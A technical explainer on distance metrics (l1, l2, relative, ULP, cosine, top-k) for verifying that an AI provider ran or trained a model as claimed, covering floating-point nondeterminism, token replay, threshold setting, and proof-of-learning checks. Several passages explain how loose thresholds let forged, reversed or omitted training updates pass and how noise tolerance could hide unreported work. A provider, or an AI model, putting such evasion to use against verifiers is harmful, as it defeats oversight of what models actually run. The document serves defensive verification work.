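# Distance metrics for comparing re-executed weights, activations and logits

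## What is compared, and what a good distance must do

A provider trains an AI model or runs it for customers and reports the results. In re-execution, a verifier checks the provider's claims about the model by repeating some of the computation from the same inputs and comparing the new numbers with the reported ones. Providers can have reasons to depart from what they advertise. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) lists lower numerical precision and pruned weights, which save money, and altered system prompts, which can push answers toward a company's commercial goals.

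The verifier can repeat a random sample of the computations instead of all of them. If a provider misreports a share *p* of its records and the verifier checks *k* records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which hardly depends on the total number of records. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, calculates that if a provider misreports one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks find a false one with a probability of about 96%. That figure assumes that each check clearly shows whether a record is false, which is hard to achieve because two faithful runs on different machines usually disagree in the last digits. The verifier therefore needs a distance, which is a single measure of how far apart two lists of numbers are, and a threshold, which is the largest distance that still counts as honest.

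To check training, the verifier compares weights, the learned numbers that define a model. It loads a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), runs the same training steps on the same data in the same order, and compares the result with the provider's next checkpoint. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a small early discrepancy carries into every later step.

A verifier can check a model in use by examining the forward pass, the computation that takes a text through the model's layers. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces a vector of activations for each token, 4,096 numbers long in Llama 3.1-8B. Verifiers usually use the last layer's activations because every earlier layer feeds into them. Ong and colleagues estimate that the full last-layer activations for 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens each on Llama 3.1-70B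 would take up 6.7 terabytes, so practical schemes send a compressed extract.

The logits come after the last layer and give one score for every token that could come next. The software then picks a token by taking the highest score or by a weighted random draw. The provider doesn't have to send anything extra for a comparison of tokens, since the customer already receives them, but tokens are a coarse signal. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, often saw more than 95% of tokens match even when the configuration was slightly wrong, and a matching token gives little information about how close the underlying numbers were.

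### Why honest runs differ

A computer stores a floating-point number as a sign, an exponent and a mantissa. The exponent *e* sets the power of two, and the mantissa *m* holds the binary digits after a leading 1, so an ordinary value has the form ±1.*m* × 2^*e*. Because each format has a fixed number of mantissa bits, the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles each time the exponent goes up by one.

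| Format | Mantissa bits | Gap between 1 and 2 | Gap between 16 and 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 7 | 0.0078 | 0.125 |
| fp16 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.016 |
| fp32 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 0.0000019 |

Language models commonly run in bf16, the coarsest of these.

Every addition rounds its result to a number that the format can hold, so the order of addition matters. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from an AI company, gives an example with 0.1, 10^20 and −10^20. Adding the first two loses the 0.1, because neighbouring numbers near 10^20 are more than 10,000 apart even in a 64-bit format. Adding −10^20 then gives 0. Adding the two large numbers first gives 0.1 instead, even though neither calculation contains a mistake.

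Rounding does the most relative damage when two nearly equal numbers cancel. In bf16, the next number after 1 is 1.0078125. Suppose one run computes 1.0078125 − 1 and gets 0.0078125, while another has rounded the first number to 1 instead and gets 0. The inputs differed by less than 1%, but the second run has lost the entire answer. Ong and colleagues trace most of the error in bf16 language models to such zeros. They compared the exponents of 8.2 million activations from 2,000 queries to Llama 3.1-8B. In 16,071 cases the exponents differed by 100 or more, which is the kind of gap cancellation produces. All but 6 of those cases were in the smaller half of the values.

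Two honest runs can add the same numbers in different orders because their batch sizes differ. A batch is the group of requests that a server processes together. A GPU splits a long sum into parts, adds the parts on separate cores and combines the results. A different batch size changes the shape of the job, and the software may then split the sums differently. Thinking Machines shows that the order mostly doesn't depend on which core finishes first when running a model, since the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one GPU, gives identical bits each time. In the post's demonstration, multiplying one row by a matrix on its own and multiplying the same row as one of 2,048 give answers that differ by up to 1,669.25. Each element is a sum of 4,096 products, some of them close to a million in size, so the difference means little without the scale of the values.

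Hardware and software versions have the same kind of effect. Cankaya found no difference between repeated runs when the GPU model, software, number format, batch size and division of work among GPUs stayed fixed. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, Nvidia's GPU software, shifted the activations by 1–5% of their overall magnitude. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran seven matrix multiplications in fp32 arithmetic on three types of Nvidia GPU with Nvidia's library. When two GPUs gave different results for a multiplication, 88–99% of the output elements differed, but by at most about five millionths of the output's scale. Counting mismatched elements would not work as a distance here, because it would report a large difference between nearly identical outputs.

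Many of the edits a verifier wants to catch cause bigger changes than this. Cankaya roughly ranks the sources of discrepancy, from largest to smallest: number format and quantization (storing numbers in fewer bits), the choice of code for attention (the part of the model in which each token draws on earlier ones), and the GPU model. Batch size is among the smallest. This ranking poses a difficulty for the verifier, because an honest change of attention code ranks just below a dishonest change of precision.

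### Replaying the provider's tokens

Small numerical differences can have large effects once the model starts choosing tokens. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego et al., 2026) describes a case on an H100 GPU in which a logit moved from 24.625 to 24.5 at step 280 of an answer. Another token then ranked highest, and the two answers diverged. The change of 0.125 is exactly the gap between adjacent bf16 values at that magnitude.

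Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, tested this on a larger scale by running 350 requests through Llama 3.1-8B one at a time, then again under ordinary batching, with 512 tokens of output each. Typically hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some answers matched to the end. After the first differing token, the next matching stretch was close to zero tokens long for most requests. From that token on, the two runs are processing different texts, so a distance between their activations would mostly measure the difference between the texts, which doesn't show whether the provider ran the right model.

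The verifier therefore joins the prompt and the provider's reported tokens into one sequence and runs the model on it in a single pass, instead of generating its own answer. At every position the model then has the same preceding text as in the provider's run, so a disagreement at position 50 does not affect the comparison at position 51. This is usually called teacher forcing. It is also faster than generation, because a GPU can process known tokens in parallel but has to generate new ones one at a time. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput at three to five times that of generation.

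Replay adds some noise even when the provider is honest, because a single long pass has a different shape from token-by-token generation. Ong and colleagues found that mantissa errors grew moderately with a token's position in the answer, since later tokens rely on stored intermediate results that already contain errors. A provider could also evade the check by writing any text it liked, running the correct model over it afterwards and reporting activations that match perfectly. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, matching activations show that the text and the activations belong together, but not that the model chose the text.

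Every input token must also match. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so tests that ran past midnight compared different prompts. This alone caused up to 37.6% divergence between GPUs that would otherwise have shown none, and a verifier who missed the date change would have blamed the hardware or the provider.

### Separating honest runs from altered ones

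A good distance stays small when only rounding, hardware and software differ, and grows when someone has changed the model, the prompt or the precision. It needs both properties to separate honest runs from altered ones. Let *H* be the largest distance among honest runs and *A* the smallest among altered ones. If *H* < *A*, any threshold between them classifies every run correctly, and the ratio *A*/*H* measures how much room the verifier has to place the threshold.

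Both numbers depend on which runs are included. The verifier estimates *H* from a calibration set, a collection of honest runs on trusted machines, and *H* tends to grow as the set includes more kinds of machine. Karvonen and colleagues ran the model Qwen3-30B-A3B honestly in a different software package, Hugging Face Transformers instead of vLLM, and some of the resulting discrepancies were as large as those from storing the attention cache in 8-bit numbers, which they counted as an edit. They left the Hugging Face runs out of their main honest pool. That choice is defensible, but the verifier has to make it before a threshold can be meaningful. *A* is even less reliable, because it covers only the edits that somebody thought to try.

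The two groups often overlap, and then every threshold misclassifies some runs. The false positive rate is the share of honest runs that the verifier wrongly flags. Raising the threshold lowers this rate but misses more altered runs. To judge a distance without choosing one threshold, researchers use the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of altered runs caught against the false positive rate. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen altered run has a larger distance than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting half. A perfect distance has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

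A distance can have a high AUC and still be useless as a test. Suppose 95 of 100 honest runs have a distance of 1, the other 5 have a distance of 10, and every altered run has a distance of 5. An altered run has a larger distance than an honest one 95% of the time, so the AUC is 0.95. But because of those 5 honest runs, a verifier who accepts at most one false alarm in a hundred must set the threshold at 10 or above, which catches no altered runs.

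For this reason, Karvonen and colleagues report AUC at a 1% false positive rate. This version counts only the part of the curve where the verifier flags at most 1% of honest runs, on a scale where chance is again about 0.5. The two scores can differ widely. In one of their tests, which used the activations of a single token to detect a model quantized to 4-bit weights, the ordinary AUC was 0.9911 and the restricted one 0.6658. Averaging over two tokens raised them to 0.9997 and 0.9854. The restricted score is the more relevant one when a false alarm means accusing an honest company, because even at a 1% false positive rate, 10,000 checks on an honest provider produce about 100 false alarms.

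### When exact equality is enough

If both sides can reproduce the same roundings in the same order, the verifier can compare bytes and needs no distance. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service built on this idea. The service fixes the GPU model, driver, software and random seed, and always adds numbers in the same order. Across 10,000 runs on two H100 machines, every hash (a short fingerprint of the prompt, logits and tokens) matched. No hashes matched between an A100 and an H100, although the logits differed by only about 10^−7.

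Gond and colleagues achieve determinism differently. Their system generates tokens quickly under ordinary batching, replays them in passes of a fixed size, and discards everything from the first mismatch onward. This works because most GPU code adds numbers in the same order whenever the input shape is the same. They designed the system for speed. In their offline tests, the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used serving program, reduced throughput by 24–36%. Their method had higher throughput than that mode in all but one of those tests, even when every request had to be deterministic. Qi and colleagues also fix the input shape, but they guarantee identical bits only within one fixed deployment, not across batch sizes.

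Exact reproduction without shared hardware is becoming possible. Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of addition in a model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, and got identical bits from those layers on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs. The guarantee does not cover attention or normalisation. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs, and it reproduced the activations of Qwen3-4B's layers bit for bit. With this approach, the provider runs unmodified software and records the GPU model, the weights, the software versions, the division of work and the batch size at each pass.

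Cankaya considers any tolerance for noise a risk, since a provider could hide messages or unreported work within it. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical comparison to remain necessary, because real services mix GPU types and software, and customers want to compare providers with different setups. Much depends on what the verifier can demand, since an inspector under an international agreement could insist on batch records but a customer of a public service could not.

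Training is harder to reproduce exactly than running a trained model. Some code for the backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight, lets cores add their results in order of arrival, so even the same machine can give different answers on two runs. Deterministic substitutes exist, though Thinking Machines notes that one common version for attention needs 40% more arithmetic. An equality check also doesn't measure how large a difference is. During testing, Alves and colleagues found mismatches caused by faulty memory. An equality check can't distinguish these from mismatches caused by a swapped model, but a distance might.

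## The main distances on one small vector

A verifier that can't require identical bits has to choose a distance metric, and the common metrics can rank two results differently by error. A vector of eight numbers is enough to show this.

### The formulas

Let *x* be the verifier's vector and *y* the provider's, each with *n* elements, and let *d* = *y* − *x* be the list of differences. A norm reduces such a list to a single size. Netlib's *How to Measure Errors*, a page from the manual of the linear algebra library LAPACK, defines three:

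- The l1 norm, ‖*d*‖₁ = |*d*₁| + … + |*d*ₙ|, adds up all the changes and ignores their signs.
- The l2 norm, ‖*d*‖₂ = √(*d*₁² + … + *d*ₙ²), is ordinary straight-line distance. Because of the squares, one change of 10 counts as much as a hundred changes of 1.
- The maximum norm, ‖*d*‖∞ = max |*d*ᵢ|, is the largest single change. It is also called the maximum elementwise error.

All three distances are absolute, meaning they are in the units of the data. The relative l2 distance, ‖*y* − *x*‖₂ / ‖*x*‖₂, divides the l2 distance by the length of the verifier's vector. A value of 0.01 means that the difference is 1% as long as the verifier's vector.

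A vector's relative error in norm can be small even when some of its elements are inaccurate. Netlib's example compares (1, 100, 9) with (1.1, 99, 11). The relative error is between 0.02 and 0.03 in all three norms, which Netlib describes as agreement to 2 decimal digits, but the first element is off by 10% and the third by 22%.

Elementwise relative error is |*y*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| / |*x*ᵢ| for each element, and the verifier then takes the maximum, the mean or some percentile of these errors. The formula is undefined when *x*ᵢ is zero. *You Only Convert Twice* (2026), a paper on high-precision tensor arithmetic, uses the absolute error for those elements. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for checking neural networks across different GPUs, instead adds a small constant ε to the denominator. The choice of denominator also affects nonzero elements. If the verifier divides by its own value,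 a doubled element has an error of 1 and a halved one has an error of 0.5, whereas dividing by the larger of the two values gives 0.5 in both cases.

ULP distance counts the steps from one value to the other through the numbers the format can represent, so neighbouring numbers are 1 apart.

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos θ = (*x*₁*y*₁ + … + *x*ₙ*y*ₙ) / (‖*x*‖₂ ‖*y*‖₂)

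Cosine distance is 1 minus this number. It is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (Schubert, 2021) shows that it equals half the squared straight-line distance between the vectors after each has been scaled to length 1. For a small angle θ in radians, it is therefore about θ²/2, so small angles give very small distances. Cosine distances also don't add up in the usual way, because doubling a small angle roughly quadruples the distance. Two turns in the same direction, each with a cosine distance of 10^−6, produce a total of about 4 × 10^−6. Schubert points out that the angle itself doesn't have this problem.

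A top-k comparison uses only the *k* elements with the largest magnitudes. In Ong and colleagues' version, the verifier finds the top *k* positions in its own vector and compares its values there with the provider's. It counts the elements whose exponents differ and, for the rest, takes the mean and median of the differences between mantissas, read as whole numbers (0 to 127 in bf16). The provider passes if all three figures are below their thresholds.

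### One honest run and three edits

Suppose the verifier computes this vector in bf16:

*x* = (1000, 4, −3, 2, 0.75, −0.5, 0.25, 0.001)

The format holds every element exactly except the last, which it stores as about 0.0009995. The 1000 is an outlier, an element far larger than most of the others.

In the honest run, the provider reports 1004 instead of 1000 and −0.001 instead of 0.001. The first change is the smallest possible, since neighbouring bf16 numbers between 512 and 1024 are 4 apart. Cancellation can easily produce the change of sign, even though it looks more suspicious. Suppose the last element is the result of 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.001, and the provider's machine has rounded the first 0.4 one step lower. Near 0.4, a bf16 step is 0.00195, so the sum comes out at about −0.001. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, a paper on testing GPU code, points out that with cancellation, the relative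 error of a correct program has no upper limit.

The three deliberate edits are:

- Edit A changes 4, −3, 2 to 3, −2, 1.
- Edit B flips the signs of 0.75, −0.5 and 0.25.
- Edit C doubles every element.

These numbers were chosen to make the distances fail, so they show what can go wrong and give no idea how often it does.

| Distance from *x* | Honest run | Edit A | Edit B | Edit C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
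| l1 | 4.002 | 3 | 3 | 1010.5 |
| l2 | 4.00 | 1.73 | 1.87 | 1000 |
| Maximum error | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 1000 |
| Relative l2 | 0.0040 | 0.0017 | 0.0019 | 1 |
| Maximum relative error | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Maximum ULP distance | 29,958 | 128 | 32,384 | 128 |
| Cosine distance | 2.4 × 10^−10 | 1.5 × 10^−6 | 1.7 × 10^−6 | 0 |
| Cosine similarity, four decimals | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Top 4: exponents that differ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
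| Top 4: mean mantissa difference | 0.25 | 32 | 0 | no matching exponents |

No row gives the honest run a smaller number than all three edits, so no single threshold classifies all four runs correctly.

### Large elements dominate absolute distances

The honest run is further from the verifier's vector than either edit A or edit B in l1, l2 and maximum error. One rounding step at 1000 is as large as the entire second element. Edit A changes three elements by 25% to 50%, but each changes by only 1 in absolute terms.

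The problem gets worse in norms that give more weight to the largest element. The honest run's distance is 1.3 times edit A's in the l1 norm, 2.3 times in the l2 norm and 4 times in the maximum norm.

To accept the honest run, a verifier who uses maximum error must set the threshold at 4 or higher. A provider could then replace every element except the 1000 with zero and still pass, because none of the others is larger than 4. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) reports a similar failure in a benchmark that checks GPU programs against fixed tolerances, where a softmax program passed every official trial by returning only zeros. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so when the list has thousands of entries, most of the probabilities are far smaller than a tolerance of 0.01.

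Dividing by the vector's length doesn't help with this. The relative l2 distance divides every entry in the l2 row by the same number, about 1000.015, so the order stays the same. It does put vectors of different sizes on a common scale, so that one threshold can make sense for several layers. The outlier still accounts for 99.997% of the squared length, and setting the other seven elements to zero gives a relative l2 distance of only 0.0055, against 0.0040 for the honest run.

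### Near-zero elements dominate relative distances

Maximum relative error keeps the outlier from dominating, since the change from 1000 to 1004 is an error of only 0.004. But the honest run still scores 2, four times as much as edit A. That score comes entirely from the last element, which moved by 0.002, less than any element that edit A or B changed. Any number that changes sign and keeps its magnitude has a relative error of exactly 2, so the honest run and edit B have the same score. The mean relative error over the eight elements still ranks the honest run as worse than edit A, at 0.25 against 0.14.

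ULP distance has the same weakness in a more extreme form. Floating-point numbers are more closely spaced near zero, so going from 0.001 to −0.001 in bf16 takes 29,958 steps, while doubling or halving a number takes 128. The largest ULP distance in edit A, from 2 to 1, is therefore less than 1/200 of the largest in the honest run.

*Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* (Kellison, 2025) describes absolute error as well-behaved for small values and relative error for large ones. A common remedy is to use both. In *In-depth*, Dawson (2012), a programmer at the games company Valve, recommends treating two numbers as equal if their absolute difference is below some small limit, and applying a relative or ULP comparison only to the rest.

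With a limit of 0.01, the change from 0.001 to −0.001 no longer counts, so the honest run has a maximum relative error of 0.004 and a maximum ULP distance of 1. The edits still score at least 0.5 and at least 128 on these metrics. Both scores are more than 100 times the honest run's, which gives the verifier a wide range in which to place the threshold.

The limit must be at least 0.002 to exempt the honest change of sign, and below 1 to avoid hiding edit A completely. Changes smaller than the limit also go unchecked, however many elements they affect.

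The constant ε in Yao and colleagues' formula has a similar but weaker effect. With ε = 0.01, the honest run's maximum relative error falls from 2 to 0.18, while edit A's stays at about 0.50. The honest run now has the smaller error, as it should, but the two errors differ by less than a factor of three. An ε of 0.001 would be too small, because the honest run's error would still be 1.

### Keeping only the largest values

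A top-k comparison leaves out near-zero elements. With *k* = 4, the verifier compares values only at the positions of 1000, 4, −3 and 2. In the honest run, all four exponents match, and the mantissa of 1004 is one higher than that of 1000.

Edit A stands out because two of its changes, from 4 to 3 and from 2 to 1, alter the exponent. The third, from −3 to −2, keeps the exponent but moves the mantissa by 64 out of a possible 127. Edit C changes all four exponents, because doubling a number raises its exponent by one and leaves its mantissa unchanged.

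Edit B changes none of the four largest elements, so the comparison can't detect it. The provider's four values are identical to the verifier's, which makes this edit look better than the honest run. Raising *k* to 7 would include the altered elements and still leave out the troublesome 0.001. Even then, the verifier would have to compare signs too, because Ong and colleagues' algorithm compares only exponents and mantissas, and flipping a sign changes neither.

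### Length and direction

Cosine distance is the only measure in the table that places both edit A and edit B above the honest run, and it does so by a factor of more than 6,000. An identity in *Accurate Density of States Estimation* (2026), a paper that compares error measures for curves describing a matrix's eigenvalues, explains why. If η is the length of *y* divided by the length of *x*, then

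(relative l2 distance)² = (η − 1)² + 2η × (cosine distance)

The first term comes from a difference in length and the second from a difference in direction. In the honest run the first term is 1.6 × 10^−5 and the second is 4.8 × 10^−10. The vector points almost exactly along its outlier, so raising 1000 to 1004 makes it longer and hardly turns it. In edit A the length term is about 6 × 10^−11 and the direction term is 3.0 × 10^−6, because changing the small elements turns the vector slightly while its length stays nearly the same.

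Cosine distance discards the length term, which here contains nearly all of the honest noise. This is partly luck, because rounding that disturbed the 4 instead of the 1000 would have changed the direction. Outliers also affect cosine distance. Doubling the 1000 alone gives a cosine distance of just 3.7 × 10^−6, so the similarity still prints as 1.0000. In real models, outliers can make quite different inputs look alike. In *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers*, Kim, Yeom and colleagues (2025) found an average cosine similarity of 0.89 between the outlier tokens of different images in one image model, against 0.26 between ordinary tokens.

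Edit C has a cosine distance of exactly zero because multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change its direction. Cosine distance therefore can't detect this edit at any threshold or precision.

Detecting edits A and B from the similarity requires high precision. To four decimals, the similarity is 1.0000 in every column. The largest bf16 number below 1 is about 0.996, so all four similarities also round to 1 in that format. In fp32, the largest number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10^−8, which is close enough to 1 to distinguish edits A and B from an exact match, but not the honest run. The sums inside the formula can lose information before the similarity itself is rounded. The square of 1000 is a million, and bf16 numbers of that size are 4,096 apart, so adding the square of 4 has no effect.

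Engineers sometimes use a variant that does respond to length. A test function in vLLM's *deep gemm* module, part of a widely used program for running language models, converts both vectors to double precision (a 64-bit format) and computes

1 − 2(*x*₁*y*₁ + … + *x*ₙ*y*ₙ) / (‖*x*‖₂² + ‖*y*‖₂²)

Its documentation calls this a cosine-style similarity and explains that some GPU programs had too much error in individual elements to pass an elementwise check. The expression equals ‖*y* − *x*‖₂² / (‖*x*‖₂² + ‖*y*‖₂²), the squared l2 distance divided by the sum of the vectors' squared l2 norms. Edit C stands out clearly with a score of 0.2. But this measure has the same weakness as the l2 distance, because the honest run scores 8.0 × 10^−6, higher than edit A's 1.5 × 10^−6.

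On this vector, two distances with different weaknesses can together flag edits A, B and C and pass the honest run, which no single distance does. A cosine threshold of 10^−8 flags A and B, a relative l2 threshold of 0.01 flags C, and the honest run passes both. Some testing tools already collect several measures. The validator in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026), which checks GPU programs written by language models, records maximum absolute error, maximum relative error and percentiles of the ULP distance for each output. Combining tests raises the risk of false alarms. If each of two tests wrongly flags 1% of honest runs, a verifier who acts on either one may wrongly flag up to 2%.

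## Comparing weights after repeated training steps

To check training, the verifier has to compare millions or billions of weights. The simplest way is to treat each checkpoint as one long vector and measure the distance between the provider's vector and the verifier's. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) presents a protocol built on this idea, and later schemes follow its outline.

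### One distance for the whole model

During training, the provider saves a checkpoint every *k* steps. It also records which examples went into each batch, the learning rate (which sets the size of each step) and the other settings. The verifier repeats the *k* steps from one checkpoint to the next. Jia and colleagues call the distance between the verifier's resulting weights and the provider's the "reproduction error".

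The raw distance between the original and repeated weights is hard to interpret, so it is divided by a reference distance. The reference is the average distance between two models that have the same architecture and training data but started from different random weights and saw different batches. A normalized error of 1 means the repeat is as far from the original as a separately trained model would be. The verifier sets its threshold between the largest error from an honest repeat and the reference distance.

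The tests used two image classifiers, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 (100 classes). Each trained for 200 passes through 50,000 images, or about 78,000 steps. In the table, "cosine" means cosine distance, and the last three columns show normalized errors for honest repeats.

| Model and distance | Reference distance | One step | Full training | Full training, deterministic mode |
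|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, l1 | 27,205 | 0.001 | 0.974 | 0.582 |
| ResNet-20, l2 | 71.4 | 0.001 | 0.955 | 0.569 |
| ResNet-20, maximum | 2.68 | 0.001 | 0.769 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, cosine | 0.83 | 0.0 | 0.914 | 0.46 |
| ResNet-50, l1 | 189,093 | 0.002 | 0.903 | 0.903 |
| ResNet-50, l2 | 58.2 | 0.002 | 0.815 | 0.816 |
| ResNet-50, maximum | 0.898 | 0.004 | 0.532 | 0.51 |
| ResNet-50, cosine | 0.847 | 0.0 | 0.383 | 0.384 |

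After one step, the error is tiny under every metric. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, so its l1 error is roughly 0.0001 per weight, compared with 0.1 per weight between two independently trained models. The cosine distances round to zero because, for small angles, cosine distance is approximately proportional to the square of the angle.

Over the full run, the repeat of ResNet-20 ended up almost as far from the original as an unrelated model, even though it started from the same weights and saw the same batches in the same order. A deterministic mode in the training software reduced the l2 error by about 40%. It didn't reduce the error for ResNet-50, probably because that model's noise comes mainly from operations the mode doesn't cover. The mode also slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. For ResNet-20, saving a checkpoint about once per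 pass through the data worked better than deterministic mode, because each repeat then starts from the provider's weights and errors have less time to build up.

Language models behave in the same way. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated the full 69,369-step training of a model with 1 billion weights, using the same starting weights and data order. The repeat ended at a relative l2 distance of 1.34 from the original, which is 94.4% of the 1.42 between two unrelated runs, with different starting weights and data orders. This percentage is close to the figure for ResNet-20. The repeat kept a slight similarity to the original, with a cosine similarity of 0.110, against 0.0004 for unrelated runs. It was still a good model, and after the first 10,000 steps its loss on unseen text stayed within 0.01 of the average for the original runs. A large distance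 at the end of training is therefore not evidence of cheating, so the verifier has to check short segments of training.

### Why the reference distance is too generous

An unrelated model is far away under every metric in the table, so almost any distance metric can distinguish it from an honest one-step repeat. But a provider who alters one update reports weights that are very close to the correct ones. Suppose the weights have an l2 norm of 100, the update between two checkpoints has a norm of 0.1, and the provider replaces the honest update with one of the same length at right angles to it. The two versions of the new checkpoint are then √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.141 apart.

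That moves the weights by only 0.14% of their norm, but the change is 141% of the update's length. If both updates are also at right angles to the weights, the cosine distance between the two checkpoints is about one in a million. The next table adds an honest repeat with an error of 0.001, an update the provider left out, and an update that points the opposite way. It assumes that an unrelated model would also have norm 100 and be at right angles to this one, which makes the reference distance 141.

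| What the provider reports | Distance | Share of weight norm | Share of reference distance | Share of update norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest update | 0.001 | 0.001% | 0.0007% | 1% |
| No update | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.07% | 100% |
| Perpendicular update | 0.141 | 0.14% | 0.1% | 141% |
| Reversed update | 0.2 | 0.2% | 0.14% | 200% |

According to CleverHans' blog post on the protocol, *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), the threshold is in practice about a hundredth of the reference distance, which here would be 1.41. All three edits pass, and even the reversed update, which undoes training instead of advancing it, produces a distance a seventh of the threshold. Jia and colleagues also suggest setting the threshold to the average size of a few updates. That is much stricter, but if the average is 0.1, a provider can skip an update of size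 0.1 or smaller and still pass.

Dividing by the length of the update doesn't change the ranking at this one checkpoint, but it measures distance relative to the size of the update. A threshold such as 10% of the update then has a clear meaning both early in training, when updates may be large, and late, when they may be small. A threshold set at a fixed share of the reference distance might be strict in one period and useless in the other.

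Cosine distance benefits more from comparing updates instead of checkpoints, because subtracting the starting weights changes the angle between the vectors. For the perpendicular edit, the cosine distance is 0.000001 between the two checkpoints and 1 between the two updates.

Comparing updates also requires more precise checkpoints. Jia and colleagues note that a provider could halve its storage by saving weights in fp16 instead of fp32. For typical weights, rounding to fp16 introduces an error of about 0.02% of the weight norm. That error is small compared with the reference distance, but it is nearly a fifth of the size of the update in this example. In bf16, the rounding error would be about 0.15% of the weight norm, which is larger than the update.

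### Thresholds that follow the update

In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) prove that there is a tightest distance threshold for any false positive rate a verifier is willing to tolerate. If honest machines repeat one update many times, their results differ slightly, and the verifier could accept everything inside a ball around the centre of those results. As the ball grows, the share of honest results inside it rises continuously from 0 to 1, so there is a smallest ball that achieves the chosen rate. The proof covers cosine distance and every l*p* norm, including the l1, l2 and maximum norms. It assumes that the noise is spread continuously, so that no single result has a positive probability.

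The proof gives no way to calculate the threshold, which depends on the checkpoint, the training settings and the hardware. The verifier doesn't know the centre of the cloud either. It usually has only one repeat of its own, and if the two parties' errors are independent and equally large, the average squared distance between their results is twice each result's average squared distance from the centre.

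Fang and colleagues show that the threshold also has an upper limit, which depends on the share of forged updates the verifier is willing to let through. If that limit is below the threshold needed to accept honest updates, no threshold satisfies both requirements.

A constant threshold has to be wide enough for the noisiest honest step, so it is too loose for the quieter ones. Fang and colleagues exploited loose thresholds to get false training records accepted. Their proposed remedy compares the provider's update *g* with the verifier's update *g′* and accepts only if

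‖*g* − *g′*‖₂ < α × min(‖*g*‖₂, ‖*g′*‖₂)

This single test limits both the length and the direction of the provider's update. To find the largest angle φ it allows, let the shorter update have length *a* and the longer one length *ra*, with *r* at least 1. The law of cosines gives

‖*g* − *g′*‖₂² = *a*²(1 + *r*² − 2*r* cos φ)

For the provider to pass, this must be less than α²*a*², which means that cos φ > (1 + *r*² − α²) / 2*r*. The right-hand side grows as *r* rises above 1, so the test is most lenient about direction when the two updates have equal length. Setting *r* = 1 gives cos φ > 1 − α²/2, and therefore

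φ < 2 arcsin(α/2)

With α = 1, the updates can be up to 60 degrees apart, and with α = 0.1, up to 5.7 degrees. If they point in the same direction, the longer update must be less than 1 + α times as long as the shorter one.

An α of 1 rejects all three edits in the example. The perpendicular and reversed updates score 1.41 and 2, and an omitted update always fails because the shorter length is zero. Fang and colleagues found that α = 1 stopped every attack known at the time, though they don't claim it is optimal. This threshold is still a weak test of whether the provider trained exactly as stated. An update of the correct length reaches the threshold only at 60 degrees from the honest one, where its perpendicular component is 87% as long as the update itself. In plain gradient descent, a provider could also pass after nearly doubling the learning rate, which nearly doubles the length of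 a single step without changing its direction.

Whether a verifier can afford a smaller α depends on the honest noise. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, provide some evidence from small models. Their verifier repeats ten randomly chosen segments of 50 steps and computes

‖verifier's end − provider's end‖ / ‖verifier's end − start‖

for each. The provider fails if any segment exceeds a tolerance, normally ten times the largest error the verifier has seen when repeating segments of its own training. Because the denominator uses only the verifier's movement, an omitted update scores exactly 1 here, and a tolerance δ below 1 allows angles up to arcsin δ.

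For one of the three model types, a convolutional network that distinguishes cats from dogs, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 across runs. The tolerance is ten times the largest honest error in the verifiers' own segments, so those errors were between 0.5% and 8.4% of the distance the weights moved. Even with that margin, the test wrongly rejected 3% of honest runs of this network. At a tolerance of 0.84, the provider's update can point up to 57 degrees away from the verifier's.

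The test rejected every run in which the provider had secretly reversed the signs of at least 10% of the gradient entries, chosen at random, or corrupted at least 10% of the training examples. (The gradient lists how the loss responds to a small change in each weight.) Both edits affect every step, so every segment fails. An edit confined to one segment can go undetected because the verifier doesn't sample that segment, and a better distance metric wouldn't prevent this.

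One partly faked segment passed because the tolerance was wide. The provider had computed 35 of the 50 steps and then stopped, which gave an error of 0.58 against a tolerance of 0.65. If the weights had moved in a straight line at constant speed, omitting 30% of the steps would have given an error of 0.3. If each step had gone in a random direction, the expected error would have been about √0.3 ≈ 0.55, which is much closer to the observed value. Omitting steps can therefore produce an error larger than the fraction omitted, but here it was not large enough to exceed the tolerance.

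### Language models and the Adam optimizer

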